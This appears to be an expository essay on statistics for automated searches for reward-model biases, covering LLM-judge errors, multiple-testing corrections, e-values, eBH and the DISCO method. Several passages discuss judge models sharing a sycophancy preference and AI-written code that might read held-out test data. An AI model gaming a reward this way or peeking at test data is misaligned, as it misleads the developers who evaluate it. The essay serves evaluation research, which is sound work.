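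The rule is often stricter than it needs to be. If neither effect exists and the tests are independent, the chance of a false finding is 0.01², or 1 in 10,000, according to a formula in *Power Under Multiplicity Project (PUMP)* (2021). The rule also misses more real biases than a single test would, because two independent tests that each detect a real effect 80% of the time will both detect it only 64% of the time.

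*p-Hacking Inflates Type I Error Rates in the Error Statistical Approach* mentions relaxing the threshold to compensate, but that would be risky here. The search keeps candidates that raise the reward, so harmless finalists typically do raise it, and only the judge test can exclude them. The correction for testing 17 attributes is still necessary.

### Clear cases and overvalued attributes

The table compares seven of the 17 finalists. The reward difference is the average over the three rewriters.

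| Attribute | Reward difference | Win rate, GPT-5 mini edits | Win rate, Claude Haiku 4.5 edits | Win rate, Grok 4.1 Fast edits | Counted as a bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triple spaces between words | 1.16 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | Yes |
| Claims to keep learning from interactions | 0.79 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.12 | Yes |
| Suggests a mental health professional | 2.82 | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.17 | Yes |
| Describes mistakes that lead to discovery | 1.19 | 0.23 | 0.57 | 0.21 | Yes |
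| Promises objective, unbiased analysis | 1.27 | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.40 | Yes |
| Includes a "What would change my view" sentence | 2.26 | 0.43 | 0.59 | 0.33 | No |
| Ends with "Hope this helps!" | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | No |

A preference for triple spaces is the easiest to call a mistake. The judge preferred them in about 2% of comparisons, whichever model made the edit, and few people would disagree with the judge.

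"Hope this helps!" raises the reward just as clearly, with a p-value below 10⁻⁴⁰ after correction for 17 tests. But all three win rates are 0.50, which suggests that the judge called most of these pairs ties, so the phrase does not count as a bias.

That seems right for a single answer, but less so for a trained model. A reward difference of 0.92 corresponds to a 72% preference under the Bradley–Terry formula, and training on it could make a language model end every answer about Python this way. A judge that sees one pair at a time cannot account for how tiresome the phrase would become. The sentence about changing one's view is a more extreme example. Its reward difference corresponds to a preference of about 91%, but the judge's verdict depends on who made the edit.

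Bharadwaj and colleagues' standard would cover such cases. They argue that a reward model should prefer a feature about as often as people do, so a model can overvalue even a feature that people slightly like. Wang and colleagues' rule detects only attributes that the judge dislikes on balance. A developer who wants to stop a language model from overusing harmless phrases needs the broader standard.

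### Advice to see a mental health professional

The confirmed bias with the largest reward effect is also one of the most debatable. Wang and colleagues give two other pairs for it besides the chemtrails question. In one, a user says a shadow government stole an election, and in the other, a user is convinced the rapper Tupac is alive in Cuba. All three edits offer the advice only "if" the topic is causing distress.

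This preference is arguably a bias because none of the three users mentions distress. Two of the original responses refuse to help, and adding the advice still leaves the question unanswered. Users could also read the advice as suggesting that their belief is a symptom of illness. A language model trained on this preference might add the advice to every answer about a conspiracy theory.

On the other hand, the advice is conditional and takes only a few seconds to read. Another user in the same set of prompts "knows" that elites harvest a substance from children, and someone who believes this could well be frightened. Failing to help one such person may be worse than mildly annoying several others. The win rates of 0.17 to 0.26 are also consistent with the judge finding the advice appropriate in a minority of conversations.

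The case for a bias seems stronger in the printed pairs, because the reward model favours the advice even when nothing suggests that the user needs it. A better test would sort the prompts by whether the user shows distress and compare the reward differences between the two groups. If the advice raised the reward equally in both groups, the reward model would be responding to the phrase regardless of the user's situation.

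People can disagree about this case even if they read the answers the same way. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 21 language models compare 50,013 pairs of responses, both overall and on 87 attributes such as clarity and detail. Excluding two judges that were strongly affected by response order, judges that chose different winners still agreed on 85.9% of the attribute comparisons. Seven human raters also agreed less on the overall winner (57.6%) than on the attributes (92.8%) across 21 disputed pairs.

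The judges weighed the attributes differently. Gemma-3-27B gave more weight to empathy than to correctness, so it might prefer the mental health advice where Claude does not. But when judges disagreed overall, they agreed on factual accuracy in only 64.2% of comparisons. Differing priorities therefore explain less of the disagreement about things like invented quotations, where one judge may be wrong.

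### How the judge can be wrong

If the judge prefers a trait that people dislike, the tool will miss a reward model's bias toward that trait. Bharadwaj and colleagues gave their edited pairs to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which chose the more sycophantic answer about 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time. With judges like these, Wang and colleagues' rule could not identify a preference for sycophancy as a bias in any reward model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 is newer and may be less sycophantic, but the rule would still miss any bias that Sonnet 4.5 shares with the reward model.

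(The human figure needs some caution. The raters' agreement score for sycophancy was 74.1%, and three coin flips per pair would give 75%. The raters may have had no common preference at all.)

Shared preferences are plausible because language models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

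The judge can also make the opposite error and dislike something people accept, which produces false biases. The search keeps candidates with low win rates, so an attribute that only Claude dislikes has a good chance of reaching the final test. Testing on new prompts will not expose the error, because Claude will probably dislike the attribute there too.

The judge may also favour a particular rewriter. Claude Haiku 4.5 comes from the same company as the judge, and its edits had the highest win rate for 11 of the 15 attributes on which the rewriters' rates differed. If the three rewriters were interchangeable, each would be expected to lead on about five. The judge may favour the style of a related model, or Haiku may make better edits. Having a judge from another company compare the same pairs would help distinguish these explanations. Either way, higher win rates make an attribute less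 likely to count as a bias, so this pattern is more likely to hide biases than to create them.

The verdict on describing the mistakes that lead to discovery reverses depending on the rewriter. The win rate is 0.57 for Haiku's edits (95% interval 0.51 to 0.63), but 0.23 and 0.21 for the others. In one printed pair, a user wants to avoid a speeding ticket. The edited response refuses to help, then lists "giving inconsistent answers when questioned" among the common mistakes, which amounts to advice on getting away with it. A rewriter could also follow the description by explaining why people who try this usually get caught, and a judge might reasonably prefer that version to a bare refusal. If Haiku did this, the description covers two different attributes, and each needs its own test.

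### Checking the judge

The simplest check is to read the edited pairs. Wang and colleagues recommend this at the end of every search and invite readers to confirm that the edited responses in their 15 printed pairs are worse. This works well for triple spaces but is less conclusive for explaining technical terms in brackets, which had win rates of 0.26 to 0.39. In one pair, the user asks for "a short answer", so the additions are clearly unwelcome. In another, the user asks whether the model hears sound, and the edit adds an explanation of waveforms that some readers might appreciate. The layout also shows which response was edited, so hiding this and shuffling the order would make the check fairer.

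A second option is to use several judges. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) had three language models judge which of two responses was more validating. Their agreement on individual pairs was only fair to moderate (0.29 to 0.41 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), but all three judged the preferred responses to be more agreeable on average. This is encouraging for bias tests, which also depend on averages.

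But several judges can share the same error. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, estimate how many independent judges a panel of $n$ is worth when their errors have an average correlation of $\bar\rho$:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\bar\rho}$$

For GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, the correlation was 0.56 on 400 pairs from a general test, so the three were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. On 300 safety pairs, they were right 71% of the time on average, but their majority vote was right only 68% of the time. Adding five smaller open-weight judges to a panel of six leading models raised its effective size from 1.9 to 3.8 independent judges. A mixed panel is therefore a better check than several of the strongest models, although its majority vote is not always more accurate.

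The most direct check is to ask people about a sample of pairs. Estimates of how often judges agree with people vary with the task:

- *DSArena* (2026) compared whole data analyses, and three recent judges, including Claude Sonnet 5.5, agreed with human votes in 66% to 67% of 500 comparisons.
- *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (2026) compared rival corrections of the same text, which are closer to minimal edits. Where people reached a consensus, the judges' label matched it 77.4% of the time if three judges had been unanimous and 57.9% if they had split. Each figure comes from at most 50 pairs.
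- *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) asked whether a response broke a specific rule. The judge agreed with people 86.7% of the time, and people agreed with each other 88.9% of the time.

The last comparison matters because a judge cannot be expected to agree with people who disagree with each other. In *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, He, Shan and colleagues (2026) recommend measuring how well each human rater matches the others and using that as the standard for the judge. On three software engineering tasks, the best judges from earlier studies fell short of this standard overall, and three newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8, were not consistently better.

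Even an agreement rate of 67% would not invalidate the bias tests if the errors were impartial. Let $w$ be the win rate that people would give an attribute, and let $a$ be the probability that the judge makes the same choice as people, whichever version has the attribute. Ignoring ties, the judge's win rate is

$$J = a\,w + (1-a)(1-w)$$

If $w$ is 0.20 and $a$ is 0.67, $J$ is about 0.40. Impartial errors move the win rate towards one half but never past it, so they can hide biases but not create them. With $a$ at 0.67, the formula can't give a $J$ below 0.33, yet $J$ was 0.02 for triple spaces, so a general agreement rate is a poor guide to a particular attribute. Errors that consistently favour or penalise the attribute under test are the dangerous ones, so the human sample has to consist of pairs with that attribute.

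Such a sample can be small when the preference is strong. If people shared the judge's view of triple spaces, seven pairs would probably be enough, because seven votes out of seven against triple spaces would have a p-value of 0.008. At the same 0.01 threshold, with 80% power and one vote per pair, the mental health advice would need about 27 pairs at a win rate of 0.21, and the promise of objective analysis would need about 250 at 0.40. Collecting 250 votes on each of the ten confirmed biases would cost only about $2,500 at the $1 per judgement that Bharadwaj and colleagues paid.

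## Controlling false findings among hundreds of candidates

Wang and colleagues tried about 320 attributes on each of 20 topics, or about 6,400 in all. If none had any effect and each was tested separately at the 0.05 level, an average of about 320 of them would look significant by chance, whether or not the tests were independent.

The problem remains even if some of the effects are real. Suppose that 100 of the 6,400 attributes raise the reward, and that a test detects a real effect 80% of the time. The analyst then finds 80 real effects and about 315 false ones, so about 80% of the findings are false. In *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery*, Sargsyan (2025) simulated an automated research system that tests 2,000 hypotheses at the 0.05 level. On average, 41% of its findings were false.

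Statisticians have two main ways to measure this kind of error. If $V$ is the number of false findings and $R$ is the number of all findings, then

$$\text{FWER} = P(V \ge 1) \qquad\qquad \text{FDR} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{V}{\max(R,1)}\right]$$

The family-wise error rate (FWER) is the chance of at least one false finding. The false discovery rate (FDR) is the expected share of findings that are false. A list of 100 biases with 5 false ones fails by the FWER standard, but many analysts would accept it by the FDR standard.

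### Bonferroni, Holm and Benjamini–Hochberg

The table lists invented p-values for ten candidate biases, from smallest to largest. The other columns show the limit each p-value has to meet under three corrections, all with a target of 5%.

| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Holm limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0004 | 0.005 | 0.0050 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 0.0021 | 0.005 | 0.0056 | 0.010 |
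| 3 | 0.0054 | 0.005 | 0.0063 | 0.015 |
| 4 | 0.0085 | 0.005 | 0.0071 | 0.020 |
| 5 | 0.0270 | 0.005 | 0.0083 | 0.025 |
| 6 | 0.0290 | 0.005 | 0.0100 | 0.030 |
| 7 | 0.0410 | 0.005 | 0.0125 | 0.035 |
| 8 | 0.2000 | 0.005 | 0.0167 | 0.040 |
| 9 | 0.4500 | 0.005 | 0.0250 | 0.045 |
| 10 | 0.8000 | 0.005 | 0.0500 | 0.050 |

Without any correction, seven candidates would pass at 0.05. The Bonferroni correction divides the target $\alpha$ by the number of tests $m$, so each candidate needs

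$$p \le \frac{\alpha}{m}$$

Each candidate without an effect then has at most a 0.5% chance of passing, and the chance that at least one of them passes is at most ten times that, or 5%. Two candidates pass. Multiplying every p-value by ten and comparing the result with 0.05 gives the same answer, and published "corrected" p-values are usually these multiplied values.

Holm's method starts with the smallest p-value and relaxes the limit after each success. The candidate at rank $i$ needs

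$$p_{(i)} \le \frac{\alpha}{m-i+1}$$

and the procedure stops at the first failure. Here it accepts three candidates and stops at the fourth, because 0.0085 is above 0.0071. To see why the relaxed limits are safe, suppose that $m_0$ of the candidates have no effect. Before Holm's method accepts the first of these, it can have accepted at most the $m-m_0$ real ones, so its limit at that point is at most $\alpha/m_0$. The chance that any of the $m_0$ p-values falls below $\alpha/m_0$ is at most $\alpha$. Holm's method therefore has the same guarantee as Bonferroni and never accepts fewer candidates, so there is little reason to prefer Bonferroni except simplicity.

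The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure controls the false discovery rate instead. It finds the largest rank $k$ for which

$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k\,\alpha}{m}$$

and accepts every candidate up to that rank. The reasoning is roughly that a limit of $t$ lets through at most $mt$ false findings on average. If $k$ candidates pass, the false share is about $mt/k$, and setting this equal to $\alpha$ gives $t = k\alpha/m$. In the example, it accepts six candidates. The fifth is above its own limit (0.027 against 0.025), but it passes because the sixth is within its limit.

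### Near-duplicate candidates

A search that generates four variations of each surviving candidate will produce overlapping ones, such as "extra spacing between words" and "triple spaces between words". Candidates in the same round also share their prompts, so if the original responses to those prompts happen to have low scores, many edits will seem to raise the reward at once.

Bonferroni and Holm remain valid however the tests depend on each other, but they are stricter than necessary when candidates are strongly correlated. Suppose the ten candidates are exact copies of one attribute with no effect, so all ten p-values are identical. Both methods then accept the candidates only if that p-value is at most 0.005, so the chance of a false finding is 0.5%, even though the analyst was willing to tolerate 5%.

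Benjamini–Hochberg accepts all ten copies if their shared p-value is at most 0.05. The false discovery rate is exactly 5%, as intended, but on average one search in twenty produces ten false biases and the other nineteen produce none. The 5% rate is an average over many searches, so a developer who runs only one will get either ten false biases or none.

Duplicates of a real bias can make the share of false findings look smaller than it is. Suppose a search reports 19 variations of the triple-space bias and one false finding. Only 5% of the findings are false, but once the analyst merges the variations, one of the two remaining findings is false. It is therefore better to merge duplicates before testing.

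The Benjamini–Hochberg guarantee holds when the p-values are independent or have a particular kind of positive dependence, according to *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022). Roughly, this dependence means that a low p-value for one candidate doesn't make low p-values for the others less likely. Overlapping candidates may often meet this condition, but opposites don't, because if chance makes "gives a shorter answer" look good on some set of prompts, it will probably make "gives a longer answer" look bad.

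The Benjamini–Yekutieli correction works under any dependence between tests. It divides each Benjamini–Hochberg limit by $1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac13 + \dots + \tfrac1m$, which is 2.9 for 10 tests and 6.3 for 320. In the example, it accepts only two candidates. *Discovering What You Can Control* (2026) compared the two corrections in a reinforcement learning task with deliberately related variables. At a target of 5%, an average of 8.7% of the Benjamini–Hochberg findings were false, while none of the Benjamini–Yekutieli findings were. Benjamini–Hochberg detected 97.5% of the real effects, and Benjamini–Yekutieli detected 95.4%. The comparison doesn't prove that dependence caused the excess errors, since a stricter limit would remove some false findings in any case, but it shows that the stricter limit can miss few additional real effects when those effects are large.

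### Why a search needs fresh data

These corrections all require the number of tests. When a language model reads scored answers and proposes attributes that might explain the scores, there is no such number, because different answers would have led it to propose different attributes, and nobody can count all the ones it might have proposed. The mutation step makes this worse, because the tool writes new candidates based on the results of old ones. If the analyst then tests a candidate on the prompts that led to it, the same coincidence counts twice, first as a reason to propose the candidate and then as evidence for it.

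Testing on new prompts solves this, because those results played no part in choosing the candidates. The analyst then needs to correct only for the candidates that reach the new test. Wang and colleagues test on new prompts twice.

| Data | Candidates | Rewriters | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training prompts | About 320 per topic | GPT-5 mini | Ranking and filters, no significance test |
| Validation prompts | 10 per topic | Three, results pooled | Corrected p-value below 0.05 for both reward and judge |
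| Test prompts | 17 in total | Three, tested separately | Corrected p-value below 0.01 for both reward and judge |

The validation step multiplies each p-value by the number of candidates that enter it, usually ten. The researchers acknowledge that this may be too conservative, but say they care more about eliminating false positives. Between validation and the final test, they manually removed near-duplicates and candidates that did not seem undesirable to people. These personal judgements did not bias the final test because nobody had seen its results.

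The correction at validation applies to one topic at a time. Each of the 200 candidates that reach this step has at most a 0.5% chance of passing wrongly, so up to one false finding should get through on average. "Hope this helps!" may be one such false finding. To pass validation, it needed a judge win rate significantly below one half, but the judge showed no preference either way on the test prompts. If nearly every validation pair was a tie, a few losses would have made the result significant. The final test is meant to catch such cases.

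Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, test candidate differences on fresh data and apply the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. Their tool compares a language model before and after a change such as retraining. One language model reads 20 pairs of answers and describes a possible difference, and another uses that description to try to identify which model wrote each of a new set of answers. In one comparison, the tool proposed 135 differences and accepted 108 of them on average at a target false discovery rate of 5%, so about five could be false. The weakest accepted differences were small. Given one answer from each model, their descriptions would correctly identify which model wrote which about 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

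Pope and colleagues also keep all the answers to a prompt on the same side of the split, because very similar answers on both sides would make the new data less independent. Related prompts should stay together for the same reason. When a language model writes several prompts for each scenario, as in Wang and colleagues' search, the analyst should assign each whole scenario to the training, validation or test data.

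Correcting for multiple tests does not make a p-value valid if it comes from data already used to search for candidates. Sargsyan therefore recommends removing the test data from the environment where AI-written code runs, instead of telling the AI not to look at them. This doesn't help if the data are public and the code can get them elsewhere. A p-value is also invalid if an analyst revises a candidate after seeing its test results and then retests it on the same prompts, because those prompts informed the revision.

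### How selection inflates effects

Selection also distorts the size of an effect, because a search that keeps the highest estimates favours candidates that scored high by chance. Suppose the true effects of all candidates follow a bell curve around zero with standard deviation $\tau$, and each estimate has a standard error of $\sigma$. Among candidates with an estimate of $\hat b$, the average true effect is

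$$\mathbb{E}[b \mid \hat b] = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}\,\hat b$$

In the earlier example with 16 prompts, the standard error was 0.375. If $\tau$ is 0.5, the fraction is 0.64, so candidates with an estimate of 1.5 have a true effect of about 0.96 on average. With 254 prompts, the fraction rises to 0.97, so the estimates are barely inflated.

Strict significance thresholds can make the inflation worse. Suppose an attribute has a true effect of 0.3, and testing it on 100 pairs gives a standard error of 0.15. To pass a one-sided test with a Bonferroni correction for 320 candidates, the estimate must be at least 0.54. The attribute has only about a 5% chance of passing, and if it does, the estimate will be at least 1.8 times the true effect. Effect sizes estimated from the same data used to select candidates therefore tend to be too large, most of all when the test has little power.

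An individual candidate can also score higher on the test prompts than in the search, as triple spaces did. Their bias strength was 0.41 in the search and between 1.00 and 1.27 on the test prompts, depending on the rewriter. Their immediate ancestor, "extra spacing between words", had a bias strength of 0.91 in the search. With 32 prompts, the 0.41 figure has a margin of error of about 0.9, so noise could explain most of the difference between the search and test scores for triple spaces. The candidate probably survived the search mainly because the judge disliked it so much. If so, selection would not have inflated its reward figure by much.

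### A near miss among the 17 finalists

One of Wang and colleagues' finalists, B1, is adding a "Notes:" section to the comments that describe each Python function. The middle of its three bias strengths was 0.56, with a margin of error of 0.38, which gives a p-value of about 0.002. The partial conjunction test doubles this to about 0.004. B1 would pass at the 0.01 level if it were the only candidate, but multiplying the doubled p-value by 17 gives about 0.07, so it fails.

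The paper describes this correction as per topic in the appendix text, but as global, with a multiplier of 17, in the caption of the results table. B1's published p-value of 0.074 fits the global version. Only two finalists came from the Python topic, so a per-topic correction would have multiplied the uncorrected p-value by 2 and given about 0.009. B1 would then have passed the reward test but still failed the judge test, where its corrected p-value would be about 0.011.

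The same ten biases pass under both the per-topic and global corrections. The per-topic correction allows a 1% chance of a false finding in each of the seven topics, or up to 7% overall, while the global correction limits the overall chance to 1%.

The published p-values can also be used to compare the methods. Dividing them by 17 recovers the uncorrected values, and taking the larger of the reward and judge p-values gives one number for each candidate. At a 1% target, Bonferroni and Holm both accept ten biases, while Benjamini–Hochberg accepts twelve. The two additions are B1, with a p-value of about 0.0055 and a limit of 0.0071 at its rank, and the long, multi-sentence bullets, with a p-value of about 0.0052 and a limit of 0.0065.

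The long-bullets result calls for caution, since most of its average effect came from one rewriter's edits. No correction for multiple testing protects against a confounded edit, because the reward difference is real and will recur on new prompts. A confounded candidate that passes the test also makes Benjamini–Hochberg more lenient towards the others, since each additional finding raises the p-value threshold.

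### Evidence that can be multiplied

Deciding when to stop collecting data is also difficult. A developer who sees a p-value of 0.0055 for B1 might want to test more prompts, but repeating an ordinary test until the result is significant increases the chance of a false finding. E-values let the developer keep adding prompts without this problem.

An e-value is a number $E \ge 0$ whose average is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. Large values are evidence against the null. It may help to think of a gambler who starts with one dollar and bets against the null hypothesis. If the null is true, the gambler cannot expect to make money, so ending up with 20 dollars would be surprising. In general,

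$$P\left(E \ge \tfrac{1}{\alpha}\right) \le \alpha$$

so an e-value of 20 is enough to reject a single null hypothesis at the 0.05 level. If the gambler bets all the winnings on a new experiment, the new e-value multiplies the old one. The product is still an e-value as long as each new factor averages at most 1 under the null, whatever the earlier results were. The decision to run another experiment can therefore depend on how the previous ones turned out.

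A formula called a calibrator turns a p-value into an e-value:

$$E = \kappa\,p^{\kappa-1}, \qquad 0<\kappa<1$$

With $\kappa = \tfrac12$ this is $1/(2\sqrt{p})$, so p-values of 0.05, 0.01 and 0.0001 become e-values of 2.2, 5 and 50. The conversion loses a lot of evidence. An e-value of 20 requires a p-value of 0.000625, far below the 0.05 that a single ordinary test requires. For B1, the p-value of 0.0055 gives an e-value of 6.7. If a new set of prompts gave a p-value of 0.01, the combined e-value would be 6.7 × 5, or about 34.

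Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications*, use this in a system called POPPER, which has language models design several tests of one hypothesis. One example tests whether a certain gene regulates the production of an immune signalling protein. The first test had a p-value of 1, which gives an e-value of 0.5. The second had a p-value of 0.0088, which raised the combined e-value to 2.67. The third test could not be completed. The fourth had a p-value of 0.00047, and the published combined e-value was 30.78, above the required 10. This figure fits the formula only if the failed test counted as a p-value of 1 and so halved the combined e-value.

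With a target error rate of 10%, POPPER wrongly accepted 8% to 10% of hypotheses that had no real effect, depending on the dataset. When the researchers combined the p-values with Fisher's method instead, the rate was 17% to 31%. POPPER controls the error rate for one hypothesis at a time, and Huang and colleagues leave controlling the false discovery rate across many hypotheses to future work.

Other methods handle candidates that arrive one after another. Sargsyan uses one called LORD, in which each test uses up some of the permitted error and each finding restores some. The p-value limit therefore rises after a finding and falls when tests find nothing. In an illustration with five tests, the second has a p-value of 0.048 and fails because its limit is 0.0025. In the simulation where 41% of uncorrected findings were false, LORD kept the rate near 1%, against a target of 5%. Its usual guarantee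 requires the p-values of candidates without an effect to be independent of the others, which is doubtful when a search tests variations of the same attribute.

### The eBH procedure

Wang and Ramdas (2020), in *False discovery rate control with e-values*, introduced a version of Benjamini–Hochberg for e-values, called eBH. It sorts the e-values of $K$ candidates from largest to smallest, finds the largest $k$ for which

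$$E_{[k]} \ge \frac{K}{\alpha k}$$

and accepts the top $k$. It controls the false discovery rate under any dependence between the candidates, and the proof takes only a few lines. Let $\mathcal{R}$ be the set of $R$ accepted candidates and $\mathcal{N}$ the set of candidates without an effect. Every accepted candidate has $E \ge K/(\alpha R)$, which means that $1/R \le \alpha E/K$. The false share is therefore

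$$\frac{V}{R} = \sum_{h \in \mathcal{N}\cap \mathcal{R}} \frac{1}{R} \;\le\; \frac{\alpha}{K}\sum_{h \in \mathcal{N}} E_h$$

Each $E_h$ on the right has an expected value of at most 1, and there are at most $K$ of them, so the expected false share is at most $\alpha$. This bound holds even when some candidates are near-duplicates, because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values whether or not the terms are related.

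A reward model bias requires both a reward effect and the judge's dislike, and each condition has its own e-value. The analyst can use the smaller of the two as the candidate's e-value. If either condition fails, its e-value averages at most 1, so the smaller one also averages at most 1.

The price is a much higher standard of evidence. Suppose an analyst tests 200 candidates with a target of 10% and hopes to accept 10. Each of the ten needs an e-value of at least

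$$\frac{200}{0.1 \times 10} = 200$$

With $\kappa = \tfrac12$, that requires a p-value of at most about 0.000006. The Benjamini–Hochberg threshold would be 10 × 0.1 / 200 = 0.005, which is 800 times as high. For a one-sided test with 80% power, however, the stricter threshold requires only about 2.3 times as many pairs.

The required p-value also depends on $\kappa$. At $\kappa = 0.2$, the same ten candidates would each need a p-value of about 0.00018. But a smaller $\kappa$ is riskier, since a p-value of 1 then cuts the running total to a fifth instead of a half. The analyst has to choose $\kappa$ before seeing the results.

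eBH is usually the wrong tool if the only data are a single set of ordinary p-values. Wang and Ramdas note that eBH on converted p-values is typically no more powerful than Benjamini–Hochberg. Even the Benjamini–Yekutieli correction, which also works under any dependence, would allow p-values up to about 0.00085 in this example. *Boosting e-BH via conditional calibration* (2024) describes eBH as conservative in practice, with a false discovery rate often far below the target. Some versions recover some power by "boosting" the e-values, which means multiplying them by a factor based on their known distribution under the null. On the 17 finalists, unboosted eBH with a 1% target and $\kappa = \tfrac12$ would accept only six biases, compared with ten under Bonferroni. The four it would drop are the promise of objective analysis, the praise for vigilance, the reporting checklist and the mistakes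 that lead to discovery. eBH is worth using because it lets a search keep adding evidence for whichever candidates look promising.

### DISCO

*Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (Madras, Wang and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) applied these ideas to automated searches in which language models looked for patterns in the behaviour of other models. One of the two text tasks was to find dishes for which a model writes longer recipes in French than in English, and one of the three image tasks was to find when a model draws cats of a certain colour unusually often. None of the tasks involved a reward model.

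The first five search methods tried were existing ones, and none used a statistical test. They relied on a language model's judgment of which patterns it had found. Averaged over the tasks, their false discovery rates ranged from about 0.4 to 0.95.

Nobody has a complete list of a model's true behaviours, so the researchers estimated these rates by testing each finding again with 100 new queries. If a finding is false, its new p-value should be equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so about half of false findings will have a p-value above 0.5, while real findings almost never will. Doubling the share of findings above 0.5 therefore estimates the share that are false. If 4 out of 20 findings have such p-values, the estimate is 40%. The estimate will be too high if many findings have the direction of the effect wrong, because their p-values will be close to 1, so the worst figures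 may overstate the problem somewhat.

The researchers then added eBH to each method, using half the queries for the search and the other half to test its findings. On average, this brought the false discovery rates down to around the 10% target and reduced the number of true discoveries by 36%. The false discovery rates were 2% or lower on the text tasks, but one method still had a rate of 19% on the image tasks. Madras and colleagues suggest that some of the proposed patterns were not valid, testable hypotheses.

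Ordinary eBH also needs the number of candidates in advance. An analyst who allows for 200 but tests only 50 has to meet the limit for 200. The team's own method, DISCO, uses the number it actually tested:

1. A language model proposes a new hypothesis or returns to an earlier one.
2. The tool sends a batch of new queries to the model under study and calculates a p-value from the answers.
3. It converts the p-value into an e-value and multiplies the hypothesis's running total by it.
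4. It freezes the hypothesis if the total reaches a set maximum or the hypothesis has had its full number of batches. In the main experiments these limits were 50 and three batches.
5. When the query budget runs out, the tool applies eBH with $K$ equal to the number of hypotheses it tested.

With 10 findings among 50 candidates, the required e-value falls from 200 to 50, and the corresponding p-value rises from about 0.000006 to 0.0001.

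Using the actual number safely requires further restrictions. The proof of eBH treats $K$ as fixed, but a search might propose fewer hypotheses after a lucky result, and $K$ would then be small exactly when a false e-value is large. DISCO prevents this by limiting the information the proposing model receives. In the standard version, the model receives only which of a few broad ranges each running total falls into, never the answers themselves. Given those ranges, the exact e-value of a false hypothesis does not affect how many others the tool tests.

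What remains is the chance that a false hypothesis reaches the maximum. The guarantee accounts for it with a second term:

$$\text{FDR} \le \alpha\,E_A + \bar K\,P_H$$

Here $E_A$ is the largest average running total for a false hypothesis that stays below the maximum, $P_H$ is the chance that a false hypothesis reaches the maximum, and $\bar K$ is the largest number of hypotheses the budget allows. In one of the team's examples, $\alpha$ is 0.05, $\bar K$ is 30, $\kappa$ is 0.5, the maximum is 200 and each hypothesis gets up to three batches. $E_A$ is then about 1 and $P_H$ is 0.00006, so the bound is about 0.052. With a maximum of 50 and $\kappa$ at 0.2, the bound is 0.12. The tool can run the last step with a smaller $\alpha$ to compensate.

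DISCO made 7.1 true discoveries per run on the text tasks and 6.9 on the image tasks. A similar method that had to fix the number of hypotheses in advance made 4.4 and 4.1. Both had estimated false discovery rates of about 1% or less, well below the 10% target, so there may be room for a less conservative method. Accepting any hypothesis with an e-value above 10 gave 7.9 and 5.9 true discoveries, with a false discovery rate of about 1%. However, this rule isn't guaranteed to control the false discovery rate, and it failed to do so in simulations where real patterns were rare.

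A search for reward model biases could use DISCO by editing a new batch of responses at each step. DISCO's restriction on what the proposing model can see would be awkward, though, because Wang and colleagues' mutation step shows a language model the exact results of earlier candidates. One version of DISCO allows this with a weaker guarantee, and on the text tasks it made 5.3 true discoveries, compared with 8.9 for the version with three ranges. Madras and colleagues leave open how to handle searches that modify a hypothesis or reuse its data.

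### Choosing how strict to be

How strict the correction should be depends on the cost of each mistake. If a developer acts on a false bias, they spend money on retraining and may damage the reward model, as when Lamparth's penalty for length made answers overconfident. If they miss a real one, a language model may learn it and carry it to every user. Suppose acting on a false bias costs $C_F$ and missing a real one costs $C_M$. If a candidate has a probability $q$ of being false, acting on it is worthwhile when

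$$q\,C_F < (1-q)\,C_M, \qquad\text{or}\qquad q < \frac{C_M}{C_M + C_F}$$

If acting on a false bias is nine times as harmful as missing a real one, the developer should act only when $q$ is below 10%. If that ratio is reversed, even a candidate with an 80% chance of being false is worth acting on.

A false discovery rate of 10% is an average over the whole list of findings, and the candidates that barely passed are more likely to be false than those at the top. Judging whether the last few findings are real would therefore take a separate estimate for each, or more data.

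The harm from a false finding also depends on what the developer does next. Reading 20 edited pairs for a suspected bias takes a few minutes, so a developer can choose biases for human review using Benjamini–Hochberg with a false discovery rate target of 10% or even 20%. Retraining a reward model or publishing a claim about someone else's requires stronger evidence, and Holm's method on fresh prompts is a reasonable standard. A developer can use the first method to select candidates and the second to confirm them. B1 would pass Benjamini–Hochberg but not Holm's method, and a few hundred new Python prompts would probably be enough to settle whether it can be confirmed.
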